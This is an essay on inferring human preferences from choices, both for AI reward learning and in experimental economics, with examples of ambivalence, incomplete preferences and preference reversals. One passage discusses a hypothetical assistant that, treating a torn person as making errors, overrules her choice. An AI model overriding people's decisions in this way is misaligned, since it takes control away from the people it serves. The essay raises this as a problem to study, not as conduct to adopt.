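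Suppose an evening's writing brings Ida no reward until her book comes out 100 weeks later, and she values that evening exactly as much as one with her family, which rewards her immediately. If she discounts the future by 1% a week, the reward when the book appears must be worth about 2.7 family evenings. If she discounts it by 5% a week, it must be worth about 169. An observer who was slightly wrong about her patience could therefore greatly overestimate how much she values publication.

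Skalse and Abate also found that, under the standard models, the ambiguity of rewards is harmless as long as the system uses what it has learned in the same environment, but it may not be harmless in a new one. An assistant that learned from Ida's free evenings might plan more of them well and still plan her retirement badly.

They measure error as the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. There may be no true reward function for Amira's choice between A and B, in which case a more accurate behavioural model would not bring the observer closer to one.

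But Amira might still be finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches someone learn from experience, such as a film fan who tries many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. The paper assumes that the learner has a fixed reward function throughout, and examines how much of it the observer can recover while she is still making mistakes.

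How much an observer can infer from an ambivalent person's choices depends on how she learns. If all we know is that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can in general recover only her best option. Someone who watches thrillers every night might like every other genre nearly as much or not at all, and her behaviour would be the same. The observer can predict her best option by assuming it is whatever she chose last time, which works nearly as well as her own learning. If she learns the true rewards over time and chooses as Boltzmann rationality describes, she still chooses worse options now and then, and how often she chooses them shows how much worse they are. The observer can then count her choices and turn the counts into scores for the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove upper bounds on the total error of this method.

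If Amira were learning in either of these ways and kept dividing her evenings equally for years, the observer would conclude that she had discovered she was indifferent. On one account, a learner whose average loss shrinks to zero cannot keep spending half her evenings on a worse option, so the options must be equally good. On the other, equal counts give equal scores. The proofs are sound, but they assume that there was a definite reward for her to discover.

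### What a single score leaves out

All of these methods treat Amira's changes of direction as noise around one set of scores. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that the way we ask people for their preferences can produce this noise. People who compare chatbot answers usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable.

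Their model is of a rational person with two utility functions, like the family and work scores we gave Amira. When someone makes her choose, she averages the two scores, but the weight she gives each side varies from one occasion to the next. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be how much better X is than Y on each side, and let $t$ be the typical weight on the first side. If the weight never strays far from $t$, then

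$$P(X \text{ over } Y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the normal curve and $\tau$ measures how much the weight varies. This has the same form as the formula for someone with a single utility function who makes random errors. So she looks boundedly rational, meaning that her limited abilities keep her from reliably choosing what she prefers. In fact she has made no errors, because there was no overall preference for her to get wrong.

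When a person has trouble telling how good things are, she makes most of her errors between options of nearly equal value, whereas in Benavoli and colleagues' model the noise is largest when the two sides disagree most. The washing-up improves the family evening by one point on both of Amira's scores, so her choice between A+ and A has no noise. Her choice between A and B is very noisy because the difference is +6 on one score and −6 on the other.

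The formula doesn't quite describe Amira. If her typical weight is 1/2 and $\tau$ is 0.1, she picks A over B half the time but A+ over B about 80% of the time, so the washing-up has a large effect on her choices. To keep both figures at 50%, her weights would have to jump between extremes, such as 0.9 for her family on some evenings and 0.1 on others, so that the washing-up never changed her choice. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of making forced choices also make rational people look boundedly rational, and jumping weights are one example.

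Benavoli and colleagues consider an assistant that can either act on its own estimate of what a person wants or let her decide. If the assistant has no doubt about its estimate and models her as making errors, it never gains by letting her decide. A forced choice between options she can't compare could therefore lead it to overrule her when she had made no mistake. This result applies only to an assistant with no uncertainty about what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment practice "flawed from the start" and want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable. "Flawed" is fair if people often face such pairs, but the mathematics doesn't show how often they do.

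A single score also leaves out why a person values something. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. A system using IRL might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and could not then infer that she would also welcome some other protection against flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks that a system could predict much more of what people want if it represented such connections between values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because he can infer this from the cousin's other values.

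Such a system could learn a lot about Amira. It might represent that she goes home because she wants to be close to her children, so that it would not send her home when they were away at camp. But it would still rank her evenings. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome $o$ by adding up its value in itself and its effects on other things the person values:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

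The result is one number for each evening. The system would represent why Amira was drawn to each of them, but the sums would rank the evenings even though she has not decided which one she wants.

### One torn person or two settled raters

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and the pooled choices can look like Amira's. Suppose Farah always chooses a family evening over work, Walt always chooses work over a family evening, and both choose A+ over A 95% of the time. If they answer the same number of questions, their pooled choices favour A+ over A 95% of the time and split evenly between B and either A or A+. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives A, B and A+ the same scores as it did for Amira, although neither Farah nor Walt is ambivalent.

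Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. Here it is the name of the person answering. They imagine a company that asks high-school students whether its chatbot should mention a grant for students from low-income families. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the richer students a little and hurts the poorer ones a lot. A model fitted to average utility would have given more weight to the size of the poorer students' loss.

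The unfairness in this case depends on there being several people. Someone has to decide how to weigh Farah's wishes against Walt's, and whichever evening is chosen, one of them loses out to the other. Amira loses something on every free evening, but not to anyone else.

The remedies differ as well. If the designers record who gave each answer, they can fit a separate model to Farah's and Walt's answers and find a definite ranking for each. This doesn't help with Amira, because all of her answers come from one person. The designers could also record her mood or the day of the week, which count as hidden context when a model leaves them out. If she always goes home when she is lonely and always works when she has slept well, they could then predict her choices, and might say that she prefers going home on some evenings and working on others. But her mood can predict which desire she will act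 on without showing that she sides with that desire.

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a method to detect hidden context by giving each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on chatbot comparisons in which people had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data.

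A low figure means the model is missing something, which could be a second rater, a second standard of judgement or a conflict within one person. The same version of the method also cannot reproduce Amira's choices. It gives each option an independent bell curve of scores. Since A+ and A each win half the time against B, all three curves must have the same centre, so the model predicts that she will pick A+ over A only half the time. It cannot represent the fact that whatever draws her home on a given evening makes both family evenings more attractive.

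## Can experiments detect a missing preference?

Ida and Amira have identical diaries, but they should behave differently if an experimenter charges them for not choosing. Ida likes her two evenings equally, so she has no reason to pay to avoid the choice, but Amira might. Economists have designed several experiments around this idea, mostly using small gambles instead of evenings. These experiments let people postpone a choice, leave it to chance or say that they don't know. Researchers also time people's choices and track how they move a mouse towards an answer.

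These experiments look for incomplete preferences, which people can have about gambles worth a few dollars without being ambivalent.

### Paying to postpone

If we make an undecided person choose, someone with complete preferences could have made the same choice. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, proposed letting people postpone the choice. He assumed that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if she strictly prefers choosing later to committing to either now.

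Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tested this by offering people choices between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. People could commit in the first of two sessions or wait for the second. Someone who didn't care when she chose might have waited for no reason, so the experimenters added a small bonus for committing immediately. Anyone who still waited was giving up money to do so. *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) concludes that preferences are "significantly incomplete". An earlier version of the study, *Are preferences incomplete?*, reports that two-thirds of the people whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness. On the experimenters' measure, where complete preferences would score zero, the average was about 17%.

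The bonus rules out indifference, but some of the people who waited may have had preferences they hadn't discovered. Anyone who expects to know better next week what she wants has a reason to wait, whether she will discover an existing preference or form a new one. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that postponing reveals indecision only if we assume a link between incomplete preferences and a wish for flexibility. Someone with incomplete preferences may also see no reason to wait. Amira has been torn for a year, and if she expects to be just as torn next Friday, she has no reason to pay for the delay.

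Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) used headsets instead of gambles in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), some people had to choose a headset, while others could pay a small cost to defer the choice to the end of the experiment. About 35% deferred, and people who could defer chose more consistently. Most of those who deferred departed from standard theory mainly by hesitating, and seldom by contradicting themselves. A model with incomplete preferences explained most of them better than a model of rational choice did. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some evidence that people who had to choose were learning their preferences by introspection, so some of the gaps in preference may have closed during the session.

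### Small improvements

Cettolin and Riedl in effect ran a small-improvement test, using two urns of 100 balls each. Drawing a ball of the right colour, red or black, paid €15. Over 21 questions, the number of red balls in Urn A fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five. Urn B stayed the same, and nobody in the room knew its mixture, because a colleague with no other part in the experiment had filled and sealed it. For each question, people could choose an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

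Suppose a person betting on red likes Urn A with 50 red balls exactly as much as Urn B. She should then prefer Urn A when it has 55 red balls and Urn B when Urn A has only 45. So if she values Urn B at some definite level, she should tick the middle box at most once. About half of the participants ticked it more than once.

People may hardly have noticed the difference between 45 balls and 55. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl had people value 33 lotteries and estimated how sensitive each person was to changes in probability. They were not insensitive enough to explain the answers. People might also have been careless, or have treated close options as equal. If so, they should have ticked the middle box just as often when comparing gambles with a sure payment, but in a separate experiment hardly anyone did so more than once.

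These checks do not rule out uncertain beliefs, the explanation Cettolin and Riedl themselves favour. On their account, people hold several estimates of what is in Urn B, and which urn is better depends on the estimate. If that is right, opening Urn B would end their indecision. Amira already knows what both of her evenings are like, so she has nothing comparable to find out.

The other rival explanation is that a person may have complete preferences but like a random mixture of two options more than either option. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate this taste for randomising from incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti summarise the results as mixed, with incomplete preferences explaining some of the randomising and other people simply liking to randomise.

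### Different answers to the same question

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to make the same ten choices between lotteries several times. In the first part, the repetitions were far apart and came without warning, and 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Later, the experimenters asked seven of the questions three times in a row and told the students in advance. Even then, 71% gave different answers to the same question.

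They did this almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these hard questions, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, and the second paid 32, 45 or 56, with 45 twice as likely as the others. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

The students do not seem to have reconsidered the hard questions each time they were asked. They typically took seven seconds over the first of three consecutive answers and two seconds over each of the others, about the time it took to move the mouse. Of those who varied their answers, 79% said they had done so on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify, and only one student said that the options were equal. There was nothing to diversify, because the experimenters paid each student for only one of these choices, picked at random. In the first part, 29% of the students also gave up a token at least once to have a computer toss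 a coin between the two lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate, but grant that it would also fit a model in which a person's tastes change between consecutive questions.

Another experiment involved a conflict more like Amira's. Each student chose between two ways of dividing money among themselves and two other people. The first gave everyone $13. The second gave the student $17, one of the others $27 and the last $1, which was a larger total but much less equal. When the experimenters asked the question three times in a row, 24 of 57 students varied their answers.

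Even so, deliberate randomising is poor evidence of a missing preference. Agranov and Ortoleva explain it with a model in which a person has several utility functions and judges each option by whichever function values it least. We can apply a simple version of this to Amira, if we assume that points on her family score and her work score are comparable:

| | Family side | Work side | Lower score |
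|---|---|---|---|
| A, the family evening | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| B, the evening's work | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| A coin toss between them | 7 | 6 | 6 |

A cautious person with these scores ranks the coin toss first, the work evening second and the family evening third. She would pay a little for the toss, and her preferences are complete even though she has two conflicting sides. If Amira instead prefers an option only when both sides of her do, she has no preference between the toss and either evening. Her preferences then give her no reason to pay for the toss, though paying wouldn't contradict them. So the people most eager for a coin toss may have complete preferences and dislike bad outcomes.

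Newer experiments confirm that people randomise on purpose but point to different reasons. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose from a continuous range of mixtures of lotteries. Many preferred mixtures in ways that expected utility theory cannot explain, and these people also tended to vary their answers to repeated questions. Permana (2019), in *Why Do People Prefer Randomisation?*, compared four explanations. A real liking for mixtures and an inability to tell apart options that differ by less than some threshold explained the choices better than mistakes or a wish to hand over responsibility. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, survey the evidence and report that people who randomise in one kind of choice tend to do so in others. This suggests that some of the randomising comes from a general habit and has little to do with the particular options.

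The effort of deciding seems to matter less. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the finding that people vary their answers, and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained this. People varied their answers most systematically when salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the extreme outcomes, conflicted.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, address the taste for randomising most directly. They work out which choices are consistent with any of several broad types of complete preferences, including types that favour hedging. They count only choices outside this set as evidence of incomplete preferences, and they find some. They conclude that indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences all contribute to deliberate randomising. The method can't rule out complete preferences of a type they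 didn't consider, but it gives much better evidence than a person's choice to toss a coin.

### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti took the simpler approach of asking people. They recruited 639 people online and offered them gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. In each of 50 comparisons, people could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them.

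People might answer carelessly if nothing depended on their answers, so Nielsen and Rigotti made payment depend on them. They estimated each person's preferences from her answers, leaving out any comparison where she had said she didn't know. Anyone they paid for this part of the experiment received the gamble they predicted she would prefer in a question she had never faced. She therefore had a reason to rank the gambles when she could and to admit it when she couldn't.

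Thirty-nine percent of people said at least once that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, but they gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons. They distinguished not knowing from indifference. When the experimenters offered a gamble against itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People also tended to rank similar gambles the same and to say they didn't know when the gambles were very different.

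This design does more than the urns to rule out uncertain beliefs as the cause of gaps. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When the experimenters repeated the study with new people and told them the exact odds, 37% still reported one. Most of the gaps therefore seem to come from people's tastes, such as how much risk they are willing to take. People also don't seem to say they don't know just to save effort. They took 10.5 seconds on average to give that answer and 8.8 seconds to rank one gamble above the other, though the difference could be due to chance.

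But someone can fail to know how she ranks two gambles because she has no ranking or because she hasn't found it, and another of the experiments shows how easily one answer covers both. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 new people some gambles with missing information. In one comparison, both gambles paid $5 if the word was not a verb. If it was a verb, they paid, in dollars,

$$6 + 5x - 2(y+1) \quad \text{and} \quad 8 - y + 3x - (2 \times 3),$$

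where $x$ and $y$ stood for amounts that the experimenters kept secret. About half of the people (51%) said they didn't know how they ranked them. The secret amounts were 2 and 5, so the first gamble paid $4 and the second paid $3. Nearly everyone would have preferred the first gamble if they had known this. Nielsen and Rigotti included such questions to check that people would admit it when they couldn't compare two options, and people did. But here their answers reflected ignorance about the gambles, and more information would have settled the matter.

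The 639 participants also had to make every comparison without the option of reporting a tie or a gap. When they had ranked one gamble above another in the freer version, they reversed the ranking in the forced version 14% of the time, and 95% of them did this at least once. Reversals were most common on the comparisons that other participants had most often said they could not make, with a correlation of about 0.8. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals may reveal gaps that people are unaware of. If reversals are counted as gaps, 98% of the participants have incomplete preferences.

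This figure is probably much too high, because someone who slightly prefers one gamble might also change her choice now and then. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't separate gaps from ordinary randomness in choice. But forcing people to choose did make their answers less coherent. In the forced version, 4% of choices were part of a circle, in which a person ranked one gamble above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. When people could report ties and gaps, 1.7% of their strict rankings were part of a circle. This fits the argument by Benavoli and colleagues that forced comparisons can create noise.

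The share of people who report gaps also depends heavily on the method. In the earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, it ranges from about 10%, when the experimenter chose for anyone who said she didn't know, to 87%, when people had to answer but could mark their answers as unsure. We can't infer from these figures how often people face choices like Amira's, because the gambles were simple and the stakes were low. Gaps might be more common when people choose between two ways of spending their lives.

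### Slow choices and bent paths

People usually take longer to choose between options of nearly equal value. A standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which Agranov and Ortoleva set out. It treats a person as adding up noisy evidence until she has enough to decide. If $X(t)$ is the evidence so far in favour of A over B, then

$$X(t) = X(t-1) + \alpha\,[u(A) - u(B)] + \varepsilon(t),$$

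where $u$ gives the value of each option, $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\varepsilon(t)$ is random noise. She picks A when $X$ rises above a certain threshold and B when it falls below the opposite one. If A is much better, the evidence mounts quickly. If the options are close, the noise dominates, so she takes longer and makes more mistakes.

An observer can also reason backwards from speed to preference. Suppose a woman swims on 60% of mornings and runs on the rest. She seems to prefer swimming. But suppose she hesitates for a long time whenever she picks swimming, and picks running at once whenever she picks that. Her quick decisions suggest that running is far more attractive on those mornings, and her slow ones suggest that swimming is only slightly more attractive on the others. If swimming leads by 1 point on 60% of mornings and running leads by 5 points on 40%, the average difference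 is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4,$$

so on average she likes running more. Response times can therefore correct a mistake that an observer would make by counting choices alone.

The calculation assumes that there is always a definite difference in value between the options. If Amira is slow to choose, an observer who relies on the model will conclude that $u(A) - u(B)$ is close to zero and class her with Ida, as the revealed-preference rule did. In the model, the only other explanations for a slow choice are noise and a cautious threshold.

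Yet people can find a choice hard even when the options are not close. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions, the first lottery paid 17 or 18 tokens and the second always paid 17. The first paid only half a token more on average, but it could never pay less, and only 6% of students varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart. In a hard question where the average payments differed by more than seven tokens, 48% did. Students also took about twice as long over the hard questions as over the rest. The difficulty seems to have come from having to trade one advantage against another, which is also Amira's difficulty.

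Slowness is a weak signal in any case. When Nielsen and Rigotti forced people to choose, the participants took 7.7 seconds over gambles they had been unable to rank or had ranked the same, and 7.6 seconds over gambles they had ranked one above the other. Timing might be more informative if one option is also slightly improved. If Ida and Amira are both slow to choose between A and B, the promise about the washing-up should make Ida quicker, because A+ is clearly better than B for her, while Amira should be as slow as before.

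Mouse-tracking gives slightly different evidence. Researchers measure how far the cursor strays from a straight line between its starting point and the option a person clicks. If it bends towards the other option, that option may have attracted her too. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli added mouse-tracking to Agranov and Ortoleva's design. They replicated the main findings for both far-apart and consecutive repetitions, and used the cursor paths to link people's varied answers to deliberate randomising.

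A bent path could help distinguish Amira from Ida, since someone who is strongly drawn both ways should waver more than someone who doesn't mind which option she gets. It would not distinguish Amira from Tess, who is also drawn both ways. People's paths also bend when they misread a label or start moving before they have decided.

### Testing Ida, Tess and Amira

Suppose an experimenter could apply all of these tests to the three women's free evenings. These are the results we should expect, if each woman is as described:

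| | Ida | Tess | Amira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays to postpone the choice | No | No, but she might pay to commit herself early | Only if she expects waiting to help |
| Changes her choice after a small improvement | Yes, to whichever evening improved | Not when she chooses calmly, because she has sided with A | No |
| Pays for a coin toss | No | No | Possibly |
| Chooses slowly | Perhaps | Often, when the work tempts her | Often |
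| Moves the cursor in a bent path | Probably not | Yes, when the work tempts her | Yes |

Small improvements do the most to separate Amira from Ida, as long as the experimenter improves each evening in turn.

Tess is harder to tell apart from Amira on a Friday night, when both are drawn to two things at once. The experimenter could instead ask them on Tuesday to choose for Friday, and offer to make the choice binding. Tess would choose the family evening even if the coffee at her desk were better, and she might pay to be bound because it would protect her from giving in. Amira would be as divided on Tuesday as on Friday, and would have no reason to pay to be held to either evening.

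If Amira ignored the clean dishes and the good coffee, and did not want to bind herself, the experimenter could conclude that she was neither indifferent nor merely tempted. But a woman who cared more about her family than she had yet realised could respond the same way, and on Tuesday she would sincerely say that she didn't know.

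## Can an ambivalent person say what she wants?

Swindell (2008), in *Respecting Autonomy in Cases of Ambivalence Regarding End of Life Decisions*, illustrates paralysing ambivalence with a real patient, Mr. X, whose case she saw in 2004 as an intern in the bioethics department of a large American hospital. He was 70, and a head-on car crash had left him unconscious, on a ventilator and paralysed from the neck down. His wife and two adult children agreed that he would not want to live like this, and his advance directive supported them. Then he woke up and told everyone that he wanted to stay on the ventilator. The next day he said he wanted to die. His family, his doctors and the hospital's ethicists talked to him for weeks, repeatedly asking what he wanted, and he kept going back and forth.

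### What his answers were evidence of

Mr. X had no obvious reason to lie, so each answer was good evidence of a desire he had that day. Together, the answers show that he had a desire to live and a desire to be spared this kind of life. They are much weaker evidence about which desire he wanted to prevail.

Mr. X's preference might really have changed from one day to the next. A man could prefer to die on a day of pain and panic, and prefer to live on a day when his children visit. Swindell cites research on terminally ill patients in which the wish to die was often short-lived. But Mr. X might instead have been torn the whole time and have reported whichever desire was stronger when someone asked, which is how Swindell reads the case. A list of his answers can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't show whether he regarded the previous day's answer as a mistake or still partly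 agreed with it.

Mr. X's advance directive was more consistent, but he had written it before he knew what life on a ventilator was like. Swindell retells the surgeon Atul Gawande's case of Mr. Lazaroff, a patient with incurable cancer whose earlier views also conflicted with his later ones. He had often said he did not want to die as his wife had, after a long time on a ventilator. But when his doctors offered him a dangerous operation that might restore some strength to his legs, he insisted on having it. He died sedated and strapped down, on a ventilator. Swindell thinks doctors should find out whether fear or denial is behind a surprising decision like his. If neither is, she would accept the decision, since people do change their minds in new situations. This is a good reason to put a considered new decision above an old one, but it gives little reason to put Mr. X's Tuesday answer above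 his Monday answer, because nothing else had changed in between.

On Swindell's account, a patient in this state has not yet made a decision that his carers could respect, and their job is to help him reach one. They should make sure he understands his prognosis, and talk to him about his religion, his independence and what makes life worth living for him. If he is still torn, they should judge which option fits best with the rest of his values and invite him to take it. They should not withdraw the ventilator while he protests, or sedate him and do it without his knowledge. Nor should they simply wait and let him choose out of fear, if he would not want to act that way. He could also leave the decision to his wife, as long as he recognised that this was a choice too.

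In the end a doctor asked Mr. X whether they should send him home with a hospice nurse. He nodded hesitantly, went home, and died a few days later. Swindell counts this as the kind of invitation she recommends. She also warns that an invitation can come too early. Her example is the boy in the film *A Christmas Story*, who longs for an air rifle but freezes on Santa's lap and nods when Santa suggests a football.

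A nod looks much the same in both cases. Unlike the boy's, Mr. X's nod came after weeks of conversation, but he had also given the opposite answer on many other days. Frankfurt, whom Swindell quotes, warned that a person can announce a decision that turns out to be "merely verbal or intellectual", because it fails to change his will. Normally we would find out by seeing whether the person stuck to the decision, but Mr. X died too soon for anyone to know.

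Some other writers on medical decisions object to treating contradictory answers as mere confusion. *'Ambivalence' at the end of life* (2012), which analyses interviews with two patients and their caregivers, argues that opposing wishes can both belong to a patient's authentic experience. Moore, Nelson and colleagues, in *Two Minds, One Patient*, point out that doctors use the word "ambivalent" for several difficulties, which may need different responses. A patient who has misunderstood his prognosis needs an explanation, but Mr. X may have understood his perfectly well.

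### The middle of the scale

Doctors can listen to a patient's hesitations, but a questionnaire often gives people only a row of boxes. Suppose Amira's calendar assistant asks her to rate an evening's work from 1 (bad) to 7 (good). She thinks about the pages she would write and the dinner she would miss, and ticks 4. A neighbour who has no strong feelings about spending an evening at a desk also ticks 4.

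Psychologists get round this by asking two questions. How positive are you about it, ignoring anything bad? How negative are you, ignoring anything good? They then often combine the positive rating, $P$, and the negative rating, $N$, into the Griffin index:

$$\text{ambivalence} = \frac{P+N}{2} - |P-N|.$$

*Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* explains that the average of the ratings measures how intense a person's feelings are, and that the difference between the ratings is subtracted to account for how one-sided those feelings are.

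| | Positive rating | Negative rating | Likely answer from bad to good | Griffin index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feelings both ways | 6 | 6 | The middle | 6 |
| Almost no feelings | 1 | 1 | The middle | 1 |
| Mostly in favour | 6 | 2 | Towards good | 0 |

Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, tried both methods on 45 people, nearly all of them students. On a nine-point scale from negative to positive, robots and staplers had similar average scores, 5.89 and 5.80. Those scores alone would hide a difference in ambivalence. Robots had an average Griffin index of 4.31, against 2.34 for staplers, and direct questions about mixed feelings and indecision gave averages of 5.70 for robots and 2.99 for staplers. The sample was small and the comparison involved just two words, but the gap was large, and it is plausible because probably few people have mixed feelings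 about staplers.

The index also loses information. Someone who gives ratings of 6 and 4 gets an index of 3, and so does someone who gives 3 and 3, though only the first leans one way. It is better to keep both ratings.

Even together, the two ratings can't show that a person is ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense. Psychologists call a person ambivalent if she has mixed feelings about something, whether or not she has decided what to do about them. Tess might give an evening's work a 6 for how much she enjoys it and a 6 for how much she dislikes breaking her resolution, and Amira might give the same ratings. The ratings are enough to distinguish Amira from her neighbour, but to distinguish her from Tess we would have to ask which wish she has sided with.

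### Mixed feelings and later behaviour

If Amira's rating hides a conflict, it may also predict her behaviour poorly. Armitage and Conner (2000), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, tested this in two studies of about 340 people each. In the first, the attitudes of less ambivalent people predicted their intentions and behaviour better but were no more stable over time. In the second, the more ambivalent people changed their attitudes more after reading a persuasive message.

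Several studies of diet agree with the first result. Povey, James and colleagues found that ambivalence weakened the link between people's attitudes and what they ate, both for low-fat diets and for eating five portions of fruit and vegetables a day. They found the same effect in another group of 361 people after taking past behaviour into account. In *Moderating role of attitudinal ambivalence within the theory of planned behaviour*, Conner, Povey and colleagues found a similar pattern across 20 healthy eating behaviours in 232 people.

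When other researchers had people record everyday activities for two weeks, such as eating fast food and preparing for classes, they found the effect for only a minority of the activities. Stapels and Eyssel mention a meta-analysis that may explain some of the variation. In it, ambivalence weakened the link between attitudes and behaviour only among people who thought they knew a lot about the subject.

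The most detailed results concern conflicts between what people think and what they feel. *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence* (Conner, Wilding and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes thoughts and feelings that differ in strength from those that oppose each other, and uses "ambivalence" only for the second. Someone who thinks a low-fat diet is very good for her is not ambivalent in this sense if she feels neutral about eating it, but she is if she hates it.

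Conner, Wilding and colleagues found that the size of the gap between people's thoughts and feelings mattered more than the opposition between them. Among people whose thoughts and feelings about low-fat food were close together, each extra point of favourable attitude went with nearly three extra points on a measure of low-fat eating, which averaged about 37. Among people whose thoughts and feelings were far apart, attitude barely predicted low-fat eating. Ambivalence did not significantly affect the link between attitude and behaviour in that study, or in another that followed nearly 5,000 British adolescents for a year and tested their breath for signs of smoking. When the researchers pooled these results with those from a study of exercise, ambivalence did weaken the link, but not once they had allowed for the size of the gap.

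So an observer should trust Amira's rating less if she reports strong mixed feelings, though the effect is uneven. None of these studies measured whether people had taken a side, so their "ambivalent" groups probably included many people like Tess, or like the dieter who has decided to give up butter and misses it every morning. Such people have a real preference but have trouble acting on it. Amira's case is different. If her rating predicts her evenings badly, that is because it was never a report of a preference between them.

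The finding about persuasion matters more for anyone who plans to ask her what she wants. If ambivalent people's attitudes are easier to shift, her answer may depend on what she has just read or how the question is worded.

### When asking produces the answer

What a question asks people to do can affect their answers even when they are not torn. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) used pairs of bets, such as a safer bet with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a riskier bet with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth a little under $4 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price for the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

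The usual explanation is that choosing between bets makes people think about their chances of winning, while pricing the bets makes them think about the prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Psychologists often describe such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them when asked, and form different ones when asked different questions.

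Constructed answers can look orderly. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed students six products, including wine, a trackball and a cordless keyboard. They first asked each student whether she would pay a price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then asked for the most she would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered about $16. Although the irrelevant number affected how much they would pay, the students ranked the products sensibly, and nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball.

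The same three researchers later found that a question could affect whether people thought an experience was good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2006), they asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. Then they told everyone the reading was free. About 35% of the first group wanted to come, compared with 8% of the second.

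Irrelevant numbers probably have a smaller effect than the keyboard result suggests. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects on the prices people gave for ordinary goods and none on those they gave for lotteries. A later meta-analysis, *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021), found a moderate effect on average.

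In choice blindness, people defend a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some people who missed the swap explained their choice by mentioning details, such as earrings, that only the rejected photograph had.

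People often fail to correct altered answers even about things that matter. Hall and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, surveyed Swedish voters about political issues before an election and secretly altered their answers to favour the opposing side. The voters corrected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of voters accepted the resulting overall score. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that people's views were still shifted towards their altered answers a week later.

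Few of these people can have been ambivalent, since people aren't torn over a trackball. So an answer that changes with the wording of the question isn't evidence that a person is torn. She may never have thought about the matter, or may care too little to remember what she said. A steady, well-argued answer doesn't prove that her preference is settled either, because people gave good reasons for choices they hadn't made.

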